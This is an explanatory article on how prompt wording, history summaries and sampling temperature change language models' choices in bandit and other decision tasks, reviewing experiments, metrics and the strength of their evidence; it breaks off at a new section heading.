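# How prompt format, framing and history summaries change language models' choices in decision tasks

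## What is a decision task for a language model, and what can vary in its prompt?

A decision task is a problem in which a language model, a program trained to continue text, must choose among stated options, once or over many rounds. Researchers use these tasks to study how models handle risk, learn from feedback and treat other players, and sometimes what they seem to value. The model receives the task only as a prompt, a text that describes the options, the setting, what has happened so far and how to answer. Changing that text can change the choice even when the problem stays the same, so it is hard to tell whether an experiment has measured a property of the model or an effect of one wording.

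Take a room with five buttons: blue, green, red, yellow and purple. Each button pays either 1 or 0, with a fixed probability that the player does not know, and the player has ten presses in which to collect as much as possible. After five presses, a prompt might report the past like this:

> Press 1: blue, reward 1. Press 2: green, reward 0. Press 3: blue, reward 0. Press 4: red, reward 1. Press 5: blue, reward 1.

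Or like this:

> Blue: 3 presses, average reward 0.67. Green: 1 press, average reward 0.00. Red: 1 press, average reward 1.00. Yellow: no presses. Purple: no presses.

The round-by-round list is a raw history, and the version with counts and averages is a summarised history. Suppose the two prompts are otherwise identical. The buttons' chances of paying never change, so the order of past presses is irrelevant to the next choice, and the summary leaves out nothing that matters. A perfect reasoner would therefore choose the same way given either prompt.

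In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave a June 2023 version of GPT-4 a five-button problem with 100 presses. The model pressed the button with the best average so far in 52% of rounds when it read raw histories, and in 99% when it read summarised histories, with no other change to the prompt. They ran each prompt format only ten times. The model's early presses in each run also shaped the history it read later, so part of the gap could come from early differences between games that grew over later rounds.

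### What the model sees

Unlike a human player, a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, therefore call such models "inherently stateless". In a game of 100 rounds, the experimenter's software calls the model 100 times and has to supply the history each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that developers who use Claude normally send the whole conversation with every request, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as independent.

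Both companies can now store the conversation for the developer. Anthropic's *Release notes* date its version, which is still in beta, to November 2, 2026. Storing a conversation only saves the developer from resending it. When a developer links a new request to an earlier response, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as input.

Anthropic notes that the earlier replies in a conversation need not come from Claude, so a researcher can give a model a history it had no part in. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They generated 50 histories of 30 rounds by pressing buttons at random, then asked the model for the next press. It chose a button with the best average 34% of the time when it read raw histories and 82% of the time when it read summaries. Because the model's own choices did not shape the histories,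 they cannot explain this gap.

Most interfaces also divide the prompt into a system message for standing instructions and user messages for the turns of the conversation. In the button experiments, the system message described the room, the goal and the rules for answering, while the user message gave the history and a reminder of the answer format. The placement of an instruction can matter. GPT-4 did not reliably write out its reasoning when only the system message asked for it, so the researchers repeated the request at the end of the user message.

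### Temperature and repeated sampling

A model does not output a choice directly. It computes a score *z* for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *τ*)

Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The number *τ* is the temperature. At temperature 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and at temperature 0 the software always picks it. If a model gives blue a 70% probability and red 30% at temperature 1, these become about 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5, and 100% and 0% at temperature 0.

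Setting the temperature to 0 hides how close a model's decision was. A model that favours one option over another by 51% to 49% would give the same answer every time, as would one that favours it by 99% to 1%. A trivial rewording that moves the first model from 51% to 49% then shows up as a complete reversal. The setting also doesn't guarantee identical outputs in practice. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed, but still described the behaviour as "quasi-deterministic".

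On several recent models, developers either cannot change the temperature or are advised not to. GPT-6 Astra is a reasoning model, meaning that it reasons at length before it answers without being asked to. Its reasoning cannot be turned off, and OpenAI instructs developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 with a non-default temperature. Google still offers the setting for Gemini 3 but strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0, according to its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*.

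Researchers have to run the same prompt many times and count how often the model picks each option. These frequencies are the choice distribution. A prompt variant is one particular wording and layout of the task. A variant together with its sampling settings is a configuration, and one independent run of a configuration is a replicate. In a task with many rounds, a replicate is a whole game, so 20 replicates of 100 rounds take 2,000 calls to the model. Both the model's sampled choices and the rewards add randomness to each game.

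### Kinds of decision task

The simplest task is a single choice between two options, such as a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $110 (otherwise nothing). The gamble is worth $55 on average, but taking the certain $50 is cautious rather than wrong. Researchers can test whether the model is equally cautious when they word the same choice differently.

The buttons are an example of a multi-armed bandit: a repeated choice among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards, where the player sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Here performance has a natural yardstick. Regret is the reward lost by not having taken the best available option. If the best arm pays *μ*\* on average and the player picks arm *a*ₜ in round *t*, expected regret over *T* rounds is

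*R*(*T*) = *T μ*\* − E[ Σₜ *μ*(*a*ₜ) ]

In the harder of the two problems that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, one button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time. Over 100 rounds, a player who never presses the best button can expect 20 fewer rewards than one who always presses it. A player who presses at random can expect 16 fewer, because on average one press in five lands on the best button.

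Keeping regret low requires both exploitation, which means taking the option that looks best so far, and exploration, which means trying other options to learn about them, even if that means a lower reward now. After the five presses in the opening example, exploitation would mean pressing red, based on a single success, while exploration might mean pressing yellow or purple. Pure exploitation does badly because a little early bad luck can make the best button look poor, so that the player never tries it again. The researchers simulated a greedy rule that tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average. In 48% of 1,000 simulated games, it never pressed the best button in the second half. GPT-4's 99% with summarised histories therefore shows steadier play but not necessarily better play, because the model behaved almost exactly like a poor strategy.

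In a repeated game, the payoff also depends on what other players do. Goodyear and colleagues had language models repeatedly choose routes through a road network where a road becomes slower as more players take it. Because each player's best route depends on the others' choices, they compared the models' behaviour with an equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which no player would gain by switching alone.

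Some dilemmas have no right answer, such as whether to break a promise to a friend to spare a stranger some harm. Because no reward or equilibrium can score the reply, a researcher can only record how often the model picks each side and check whether those rates change when the prompt is reworded. Prompt effects therefore undermine conclusions most in these tasks.

### Prompt factors

A prompt factor is a feature of the prompt that an experimenter varies. Most experiments on decision tasks vary one or more of six factors. Framing covers the setting, emphasis or wording in which a decision appears, but experimenters often vary the setting separately, so it has its own row in the table.

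| Prompt factor | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Buttons in a room | Advertisements on a web page |
| Other framing | Neutral description | A hint that good play balances exploration and exploitation |
| History format | Raw list of rounds | Counts and averages per option |
| Reasoning instruction | Answer at once | Think step by step, then answer |
| Answer format | Name one option | Give a probability for every option |
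| Option order | Blue listed first | Purple listed first |

When a model follows the step-by-step instruction, the reasoning it writes before its answer is called chain-of-thought. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used two versions of every factor in the table except option order, which gave them 32 prompt designs.

Some of these edits change the problem more than others. Listing purple first changes nothing relevant to the choice, whereas the hint about exploration gives the player advice. Other edits change the facts available. In some of their prompts, Goodyear and colleagues replaced each player's past payoffs with its regrets, here the gap between what the player got in a round and what the best action would have paid. The regret shows whether another road would have been faster, which the payoff alone does not, so a model that switches roads after reading it may be using that information.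 Before treating a changed choice as a fault, one has to check that both prompts contained the same information.

### Measuring prompt sensitivity

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) define prompt sensitivity as how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its prompt. They found that the template around a question typically changed the model's raw scores more than the question itself did. Much of the older evidence comes from tests with correct answers, where researchers can measure sensitivity as a change in accuracy. Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, according to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

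Accuracy can't measure prompt sensitivity when a task has no correct answer. For decision tasks, prompt sensitivity is better understood as the difference between the choice distributions under two prompt variants. If a model takes the sure $50 in 80% of runs under one wording and 55% under another, the difference is 25 percentage points, which fully describes the change when there are only two options.

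With more options, total variation distance adds up the changes. For distributions *p* and *q* over options *c*, it is

TVD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ𝒸 |*p*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)|

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no option in common. Suppose a new prompt changes blue's share of the answers from 40% to 20%, green's from 20% to 10%, red's from 20% to 40% and yellow's from 20% to 30%. No button's share changes by more than 20 percentage points, but the distance is 0.30 because three answers in ten have shifted to a different button. Errica and colleagues use this formula to compare a model's answers on different items, and it works just as well for comparing prompts.

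They measure sensitivity itself differently, by averaging the model's answer distribution over 30 rephrasings and computing the entropy of that average (how spread out it is), scaled from 0 to 1. This suits their near-deterministic setup. It would mislead at temperature 1, where a model that split its answers evenly under every wording would get the maximum score even though the wording had no effect.

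The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model's choice differs between two prompt variants. It is easy to collect because it needs only one answer per prompt on each of many problems. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a measure close to its complement, *output consistency*, which is the share of items on which a model gives identical answers across prompt templates. Because the paper uses five templates and one different answer makes an item inconsistent, its figure is not comparable with a flip rate between two prompts.

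A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so comparing one answer from each of two prompts doesn't reliably show whether the wording matters. Suppose the model picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 under both prompts, so the wording has no effect. The chance of drawing A and then B is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the reverse is equally likely, so the two answers differ 42% of the time. Now suppose the wording lowers the probability of A by 30 points, from 0.9 to 0.6. The two answers differ with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, which is also 42%.

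Running each prompt more than once separates the two cases, because it measures how often the model's choice changes when the prompt stays the same. In the case with no effect, that rate is also 42%, so the rewording adds no flips. In the other case, two runs of the same prompt differ 18% of the time under one wording and 48% under the other. The average is 33%, and the flip rate between prompts is 9 points higher. For two options with independent draws, this excess always equals the square of the change in probability, here 0.3² = 0.09. Modest effects are therefore very hard to detect this way, since a real shift of 10 percentage points raises the flip rate by only one point.

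## Can the prompt decide whether a model explores?

Modest prompt effects are hard to detect, but the effects on exploration appear large. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-4 in ten configurations of the five-button game, and its play resembled a competent strategy in only one. In seven others, it stopped pressing the best button in a sizable share of games, and in the remaining two, it kept spreading its presses over all five buttons until the end.

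### The 2024 experiment

The researchers gave each configuration a five-letter code, which covers the five factors behind their 32 prompt designs and the temperature.

| Letter | Factor | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setting | B: buttons; A: advertisements |
| 2 | Framing | N: neutral; S: suggestive |
| 3 | History | R: raw; S: summarised |
| 4 | Reasoning | N: none; C: chain-of-thought; C̃: chain-of-thought with a repeated reminder |
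| 5 | Temperature and answer | 0 or 1: temperature, naming one option; D: a probability for every option, at temperature 0 |

The basic configuration, BNRN0, has buttons, neutral framing, a raw history, no reasoning and temperature 0. The successful configuration was BSSC̃0. Its suggestive framing is slight. The paper's example prompt begins "You are a bandit algorithm in a room with 5 buttons", while the neutral version begins "You are in a room". The hint in the advertisement version is much more explicit, advising the model to balance exploration and exploitation.

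GPT-4 had 72 possible configurations, counting the temperature settings and the repeated reminder. Because GPT-4 was expensive and slow, the researchers ran ten of these with the buttons, with ten replicates each. GPT-3.5 was cheap enough to run in all 48 of its configurations, with 20 replicates each. They also tried Llama 2, a small model that they hosted themselves. Most games lasted 100 rounds and used the hard problem, in which one button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time. An easier problem had four buttons, one that gave a reward 75% of the time and three that did so 25% of the time.

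For comparison, they simulated 1,000 games with each of three standard algorithms. Greedy is the rule already described, which stops exploring once it has tried every button. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each button's average and presses the button with the highest total:

score(*a*) = average reward of *a* + √(1 / *n*ₐ)

Here *n*ₐ is the number of times it has pressed button *a*. A button with an average of 0.50 after 4 presses scores 1.00, while one with an average of 0.60 after 25 presses scores 0.80, so UCB presses the button with fewer presses. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each button's chance of paying, draws one value from each distribution and presses the button with the highest draw. A button with few presses has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even when its average is low.

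### Two ways to fail

The researchers could not tell good play from bad by rewards alone in games this short. Luck shifts the total of a 100-round game by about 5 rewards up or down (one standard deviation), and always pressing the best button earns only 20 more rewards on average than never pressing it. They therefore looked at which buttons the model pressed.

A suffix failure is a game in which the player never presses the best button from some round *t* to the end. Let SuffFail(*t*, *r*) be 1 if that happens in replicate *r* and 0 otherwise. Over *N* replicates, the failure rate is

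SuffFailFreq(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σᵣ SuffFail(*t*, *r*)

The researchers usually set *t* to half the length of the game. A player who has stopped pressing the best button learns nothing new about it, so a longer game is unlikely to help.

The other problem is a uniform-like failure, in which the player keeps pressing all the buttons about equally and never acts on what it has learned. If *f*ₐ(*r*) is button *a*'s share of the presses in replicate *r*, the statistic is the smallest share, averaged over replicates:

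MinFrac = (1/*N*) Σᵣ minₐ *f*ₐ(*r*)

Multiplying it by the number of buttons, *K*, gives a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means every button was pressed equally often. Three invented games of 20 presses each, with blue as the best button, illustrate the two statistics.

| Presses 1–5 | Presses 6–20 | SuffFail(10) | *K* × smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button once | Green every time | 1 | 5 × 1/20 = 0.25 |
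| Each button once | Blue every time | 0 | 5 × 1/20 = 0.25 |
| Each button once | Each button three more times, in rotation | 0 | 5 × 4/20 = 1.00 |

Across the three games, the suffix failure rate is 0.33 and *K* × MinFrac is 0.50. A low MinFrac doesn't prove good play, since the player who settled on green has the same value as the player who settled on blue. To identify uniform-like failures, the researchers looked for values that were well above those of UCB and Thompson sampling and did not fall as the game went on, but they set no cut-off.

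### What the prompt changed

These are the main GPT-4 results on the hard problem after 100 rounds. "Greedy presses" is the share of rounds in which the player chose a button with the best average so far. The median reward is scaled so that 0 is the expected reward from never pressing the best button and 1 is the expected reward from always pressing it.

| Player | Suffix failures | *K* × MinFrac | Greedy presses | Median reward |
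|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt (BNRN0) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Summary only (BNSN0) | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Hint only (BSRN0) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Chain-of-thought only (BNRC0) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| All three (BSSC0) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| All three, reminder repeated (BSSC̃0) | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Basic, answering in probabilities (BNRND) | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
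| UCB | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With only the summary, the hint or chain-of-thought added, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in 50% to 70% of games, no better than with the basic prompt. Combining all three lowered the rate to 30%, and repeating the request to think step by step at the end of the user message reduced it to zero. The repetition also made GPT-4 much less greedy and brought its play close to Thompson sampling.

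Asking for probabilities also eliminated suffix failures, but it made GPT-4 press the buttons nearly equally often. In 20 further games of 200 rounds, the least-pressed button's share of presses did not decline over time, and GPT-4 earned clearly less than the standard algorithms.

GPT-4's results can't show which ingredients the successful prompt needs, because the researchers skipped most of the intermediate combinations. For GPT-3.5 they ran all of them. Its suffix failure rates with the buttons at temperature 0 were:

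| Framing | Raw history | Raw history, chain-of-thought | Summary | Summary, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Suggestive | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With a raw history, the hint reduced failures and chain-of-thought increased them. With a summary, GPT-3.5 failed in 85% of games whatever else the prompt contained. It did worse than Greedy because Greedy tries every button once, whereas GPT-3.5 left some button untried in nearly every game. Together, the hint, summary and chain-of-thought cut GPT-4's failure rate from 50% to 30% but raised GPT-3.5's from 50% to 85%.

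The effect of an ingredient also depends on the rest of the prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a concurrent study in which Park and colleagues got both GPT-4 and GPT-4o to play the hard problem well for 100 rounds. Their prompt asked for reasoning and for probabilities, the answer format that had made GPT-4 play too evenly. It also presented past rewards in a reweighted form, and without the reweighting both models failed. More than one prompt can therefore get GPT-4 to explore, and the finding that only one configuration worked applies only to the ten that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried.

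### How strong is the evidence?

GPT-4's median reward was lower with the successful prompt (0.47) than with the failing basic prompt (0.63). The difference is only about 3 rewards in 100 rounds, which could easily be luck over ten games. But the successful prompt also did worse in a follow-up with 40 games of 200 rounds, where its median was 0.54, against 0.65 for the same prompt with a raw history and 0.60 for Greedy.

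A median overstates the performance of a player that fails in fewer than half its games, because the middle game is one that went well. Exploration also lowers rewards early and raises them later. The successful prompt's advantage should therefore appear mainly in longer games, where a player stuck on a worse button loses another 20 rewards every 100 rounds. Results with the basic prompt fit this account. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in more than 60% of 20 games and earned much less than UCB or Thompson sampling. However, the researchers never ran the successful prompt for more than 200 rounds, so its long-run advantage is an extrapolation from its low failure rate.

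The failure rates themselves come from few games. With the three additions, GPT-4 failed in 3 games out of 10 without the repeated reminder and in 0 out of 10 with it. If the reminder made no difference, the three failures would all land in the same group of ten with probability

2 × C(10, 3) / C(20, 3) = 2 × 120 / 1,140 ≈ 0.21

This is the two-sided *p*-value from Fisher's exact test, and it is far too high to conclude that the reminder made a difference. In the follow-up, failures rose from about 1 in 40 with the summary to 5 in 40 with a raw history, but that difference could also be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.20). The researchers would have needed roughly 110 games per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With two prompts and 200 rounds per game, that is 44,000 calls to the model, nearly as many as the whole GPT-4 study used.

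The contrast between the basic prompt and the successful one is more convincing. The basic prompt failed in five of ten games and the successful one in none (*p* ≈ 0.03). In the longer runs, the basic prompt failed in more than 60% of games and the successful one in about 1 in 40. This contrast still calls for some caution because the successful prompt was the best of ten. The experiment supports the claim that the prompt as a whole changed how GPT-4 explored, but not a claim about any one part of it.

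The finding is also narrow. The published results for the successful prompt cover only the hard problem with buttons. On the easy problem with buttons, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in any configuration the researchers tried, though they ran only three games of each. It mostly played greedily there, which works well when the best button stands out.

### Did GPT-4 fail to explore or fail to read the history?

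A player can get stuck on a bad option because it doesn't try the others enough, or because it misjudges the results it already has. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested only how well models judge existing results. They generated histories of results for five options and asked the model to name the option with the highest average. Every option had the same number of results, so the task required no exploration.

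GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long histories and close averages, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. Harris and Slivkins see the older models' errors as a partial explanation of the 2024 failures with raw histories. The explanation is only partial because better arithmetic would not have fixed GPT-4's failures with a summary alone. In those games, GPT-4 nearly always pressed the button with the best average, so it had no trouble reading the results, but it still abandoned the best button in 6 games out of 10 because it didn't go back to buttons that had started badly.

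GPT-3.5's single choices from ready-made histories don't resolve the question either, because one choice from a fixed history is weak evidence of whether a model explores enough over a full game. When the 2024 researchers gave such histories to the standard algorithms, the results depended heavily on where the histories came from. UCB, a sound algorithm, chose the least-tried button 46% of the time after random play and 9% of the time after its own play.

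### Telling the model to explore

A prompt can also state directly what the model should do. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, changed one phrase in the goal. In one version, the goal was to maximise reward by "pulling the arm with the highest probability of success", and in the other it was to do so by "finding out which arm has" the highest probability. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 with three and five arms.

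With the "pulling" version, the models often committed early to a poor arm. The "finding out" version improved exploration, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret. With this wording, GPT-4 rivalled UCB and Thompson sampling in two-armed games when the arms' reward probabilities differed by at least 0.4, but it struggled when they differed by 0.2, the gap in the hard five-button problem. "Pulling the arm with the highest probability" can be read as an order to exploit, so the models were following slightly different instructions, which makes the result weaker evidence of instability.

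Explicitly telling a model to explore has mixed results. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) adapted the successful 2024 prompt for three newer models (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B). The models chose among three options with different rewards, and the researchers varied the options' names. In the main results, the rewards had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. Regret ranged from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst.

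With random strings as names, Gemini's regret was 0.15, the same as UCB's, and Qwen's was 0.15 or 0.16. When the researchers called the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the setting, and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00. Gemini's stayed between 0.17 and 0.27, although it rose to 0.56 with misleading descriptive names in a clothing-recommendation task. A prompt modelled on the one that got GPT-4 to explore didn't stop Qwen and OLMo, both newer models, from following misleading labels and rarely trying the alternatives.

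Austin and colleagues then added a warning that names might mislead, which led the models to try slightly more options. Adding "Make sure to explore" as well had a much larger effect. Both additions usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, because a model that could have trusted the names now used turns to check them. The effects varied widely between models and tasks, and each condition had only ten replicates. The instruction reliably increased exploration, but whether that was an improvement depended on whether the names were misleading, which the prompt's author would not normally know.

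### Early commitment in later models

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) is the closest repeat of the 2024 measurements. It had a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, play 20 games of 500 rounds at each of several temperatures. At temperatures 0 and 0.7, the suffix failure rate was 0.90 and the best arm received exactly 10% of the choices. The model would produce these results if it picked an arm at the start of each game, never switched, and happened to pick the best arm in 2 of the 20 games.

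Temperature 1 barely helped, with a failure rate of 0.85. At 1.5 the failures disappeared and regret fell from 90 to about 35, lower than Greedy's 49 but well above UCB's 18. For this model, changing one sampling setting achieved what took a whole set of prompt changes in the 2024 study.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found the same tendency to stick with one option in larger models. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose between two planets for 100 rounds, and both planets paid off 25% of the time. The models saw a raw history and could answer with only one token, which left no room for reasoning. At temperature 0, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of 200 games. Human players in earlier research split their choices almost evenly on average.

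Since the planets were equally good, this persistence did not lower the models' scores. In the other half of the experiment, Planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%. At temperature 0, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds. But they also almost always visited X first, so a model that never tried Y would have scored just as well. A version with the better planet listed second would have tested whether the models could recover from a bad start.

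*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one with a 60% chance of answering correctly and the other with 50%. The prompt had all the main elements of the successful 2024 prompt: a summary of each peer's record, a request to reason carefully and a hint that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Across 30 games, all three models still tended to send nearly every question to one peer, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others but often settled on one peer early.

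Settling early is more reasonable here than in the five-button game. After 25 questions to each peer, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so even a careful player could not reliably detect a true difference of 10 points. Sending every question to the worse peer would give only 5 fewer correct answers on average than sending them all to the better one. Qwen's behaviour is harder to justify, because it frequently sent almost every question to the worse peer even when the peers' chances of answering correctly were 10% and 50%.

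Choi and colleagues also tested whether Qwen lacked a strategy or couldn't carry one out. They set the peers' chances to 60% and 40% and counted the games in which Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. This happened in 50% of games with the ordinary prompt, 23% when the prompt gave the UCB formula, and none when it also gave the computed UCB scores. Qwen could act on the scores but couldn't reliably compute them, so in the version that worked, an external calculation determined how much it explored.

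### What about reasoning models?

Reasoning models seem to have improved more at using evidence than at gathering it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the odd one out. Only the final answer counts, so there is no reward to exploit while sampling.

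Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the losses from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points but the losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing the conclusion, but every model sampled worse than people did. The best approach in this game is to keep testing the button that currently looks most suspicious. GPT-5 without extended reasoning instead chose buttons almost regardless of the evidence, which is closer to a uniform-like failure than to the premature commitment of a suffix failure.

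Reasoning did help in a more standard bandit task. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that when the arms' payoffs stayed fixed, reasoning raised the models' directed exploration (trying an option because little is known about it) to human levels. When the payoffs changed over time, the models still explored less effectively than people.

None of these experiments tests a current frontier model on the noisy five-button game that GPT-4 failed. Harris and Slivkins tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 only on exploitation, and GPT-5 chose between two options that were hard to tell apart. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB, but it is a small model and the rewards in that comparison had no noise. Early commitment clearly persists in some models newer than GPT-4, but it is untested whether models of GPT-6 Astra's generation still need a special prompt to avoid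 it.

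## How does the report of past rounds change the next choice?

In the five-button game, replacing the list of past presses with counts and averages made GPT-4 much greedier but no better at exploring. A summary shortens the text, does arithmetic that the model would otherwise have to do, and leaves out the order of events. Losing the order hurts performance in some tasks but not in others.

### What a summary keeps and discards

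Suppose a game has two buttons, and the first ten rounds go like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Blue | Green | Blue | Blue | Green | Blue | Green | Blue | Green | Blue |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A summary condenses the ten rounds to two lines:

> Blue: 6 presses, average reward 0.67. Green: 4 presses, average reward 0.50.

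Gurjar and colleagues reported past rounds in this form, with one line per button, so their prompt hardly grew as the game went on. A raw history would have added a line every round.

Blue looks slightly better if each button's chance of paying is fixed, but the chances might instead drift over time. Blue paid on its first four presses and failed on its last two, while green failed on its first two and paid on its last two. If the chances drift, someone who reads the full list has good reason to press green next, whereas someone who reads the summary would probably stay with blue. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* includes a task like this with four arms, whose average rewards drift from round to round.

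A summary that gives recent rounds more weight would fix the problem. If each result loses 20% of its weight with every round that passes, blue's average becomes 0.38 and green's 0.73. But the designer has to know in advance that the rewards drift, and roughly how fast, whereas a raw history leaves that judgement to the model.

### When does a summary contain enough?

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, give a formal criterion. They use the word textualisation for a rule φ that turns a history *H* into text. A textualisation is sufficient if, in the long run, the best player who reads only φ(*H*) has the same average regret per round as the best player who reads the raw history:

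lim *T*→∞ [ inf { *R*(*T*)/*T* : players who read φ(*H*) } − inf { *R*(*T*)/*T* : players who read *H* } ] = 0

Here *R*(*T*) is the expected regret over *T* rounds, and inf is the lowest value that any player in the group can reach or approach. Counts and averages are sufficient when the buttons' chances are fixed, because UCB uses only these and its average regret falls to zero. They are generally not sufficient when the chances drift, because a player with the raw history can follow changes that the averages hide.

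The criterion is lenient because it concerns only the long run. A summary can satisfy it and still leave the player with high regret in the first 100 rounds. Even averages without counts would be enough, as long as the player knows the round number. The player could try the buttons in rotation on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, press the one with the highest average in all other rounds, and bring its average regret down to zero in the long run.

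The criterion also concerns what the best possible player would need. A raw history and a good summary are both sufficient for that player, but a particular language model may play much better with one than with the other.

### Raw and summarised histories in 16 bandit tasks

Nie and colleagues built 16 bandit tasks. Each had 5 or 20 options, with either meaningless names such as "Video AA" or descriptive ones such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". Rewards were either 0 or 1 or drawn from a bell curve, and each combination had an easy and a hard version. Four Google models played each task 30 times with each of several history formats.

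One of the formats, algorithm-guided support, adds part of UCB's calculation to the summary. For each option, the prompt gives the average reward so far and an exploration bonus, α√(ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the round, *n* is the number of times the player has chosen the option and α sets how much to explore. After the ten rounds above, with α = 1, blue would have an average of 0.67 and a bonus of 0.62, and green would have 0.50 and 0.76. The model only has to add the two numbers for each option and pick the option with the higher total, which here is blue (1.29 against 1.26).

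Because reward scales differ between tasks, the researchers ranked players by win rate. A player is a model combined with a method, and there were about 32 of them. On each task, a statistical test compares two players' total rewards over their 30 games. The player with significantly higher rewards (*p* < 0.05) wins, and if the difference is not significant, neither does. The win rate is the share of comparisons a player wins across all opponents and tasks. In the paper's example, a player that beats one opponent on 12 of the 16 tasks and another on 4 has a win rate of 16/32, or 50%.

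| History format | Gemma-2B | Gemma-9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Summarised | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Algorithm-guided support | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% |

UCB had a win rate of 90.6%. Summaries helped the two Gemini models and the smallest model, Gemma-2B, but halved Gemma-9B's win rate. Each player had about 500 comparisons, so with summaries Gemini 1.5 Pro won roughly 75 more and Gemma-9B about 25 fewer. These comparisons overlap heavily because each set of 30 games is reused against every opponent, so Gemma-9B's drop is weak evidence that summaries harm small models. Win rates also don't show how much reward a format gained, or whether Gemini 1.5 Pro with summaries beat the same model with raw histories in direct comparisons.

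Adding UCB's bonuses to the summary did not raise any of the four win rates. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the effect of algorithm-guided support depended on the number of options, which the overall figure doesn't show. Compared with raw histories, this support lowered its win rate from 33.6% to 26.6% with 5 options and raised it from 21.9% to 37.9% with 20. Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate rose in both cases.

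Summaries did not prevent early commitment either. In the tasks with rewards of 0 or 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash with summaries had chosen the best option 9.3% of the time after 100 rounds and 10.7% after 1,000. UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65.0% over the same rounds. Random choice would pick the best option 20% of the time with 5 options and 5% with 20.

The researchers also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash further on games that UCB had played. Training on raw histories of these games raised its win rate to 65.6%, higher than any result in the table. Training on a condensed format gave only 28.3%, about the same as without training. (The researchers describe the condensed format as summaries in the paper's text but as algorithm-guided support in a table.) When they instead put a few of UCB's games in the prompt as examples, the condensed format did better, with a win rate of 50.2% compared with 27.5%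 for raw histories. They suggest that training lets a model learn finer patterns from complete sequences, whereas a handful of examples works best when concise.

### Eight ways to report traffic

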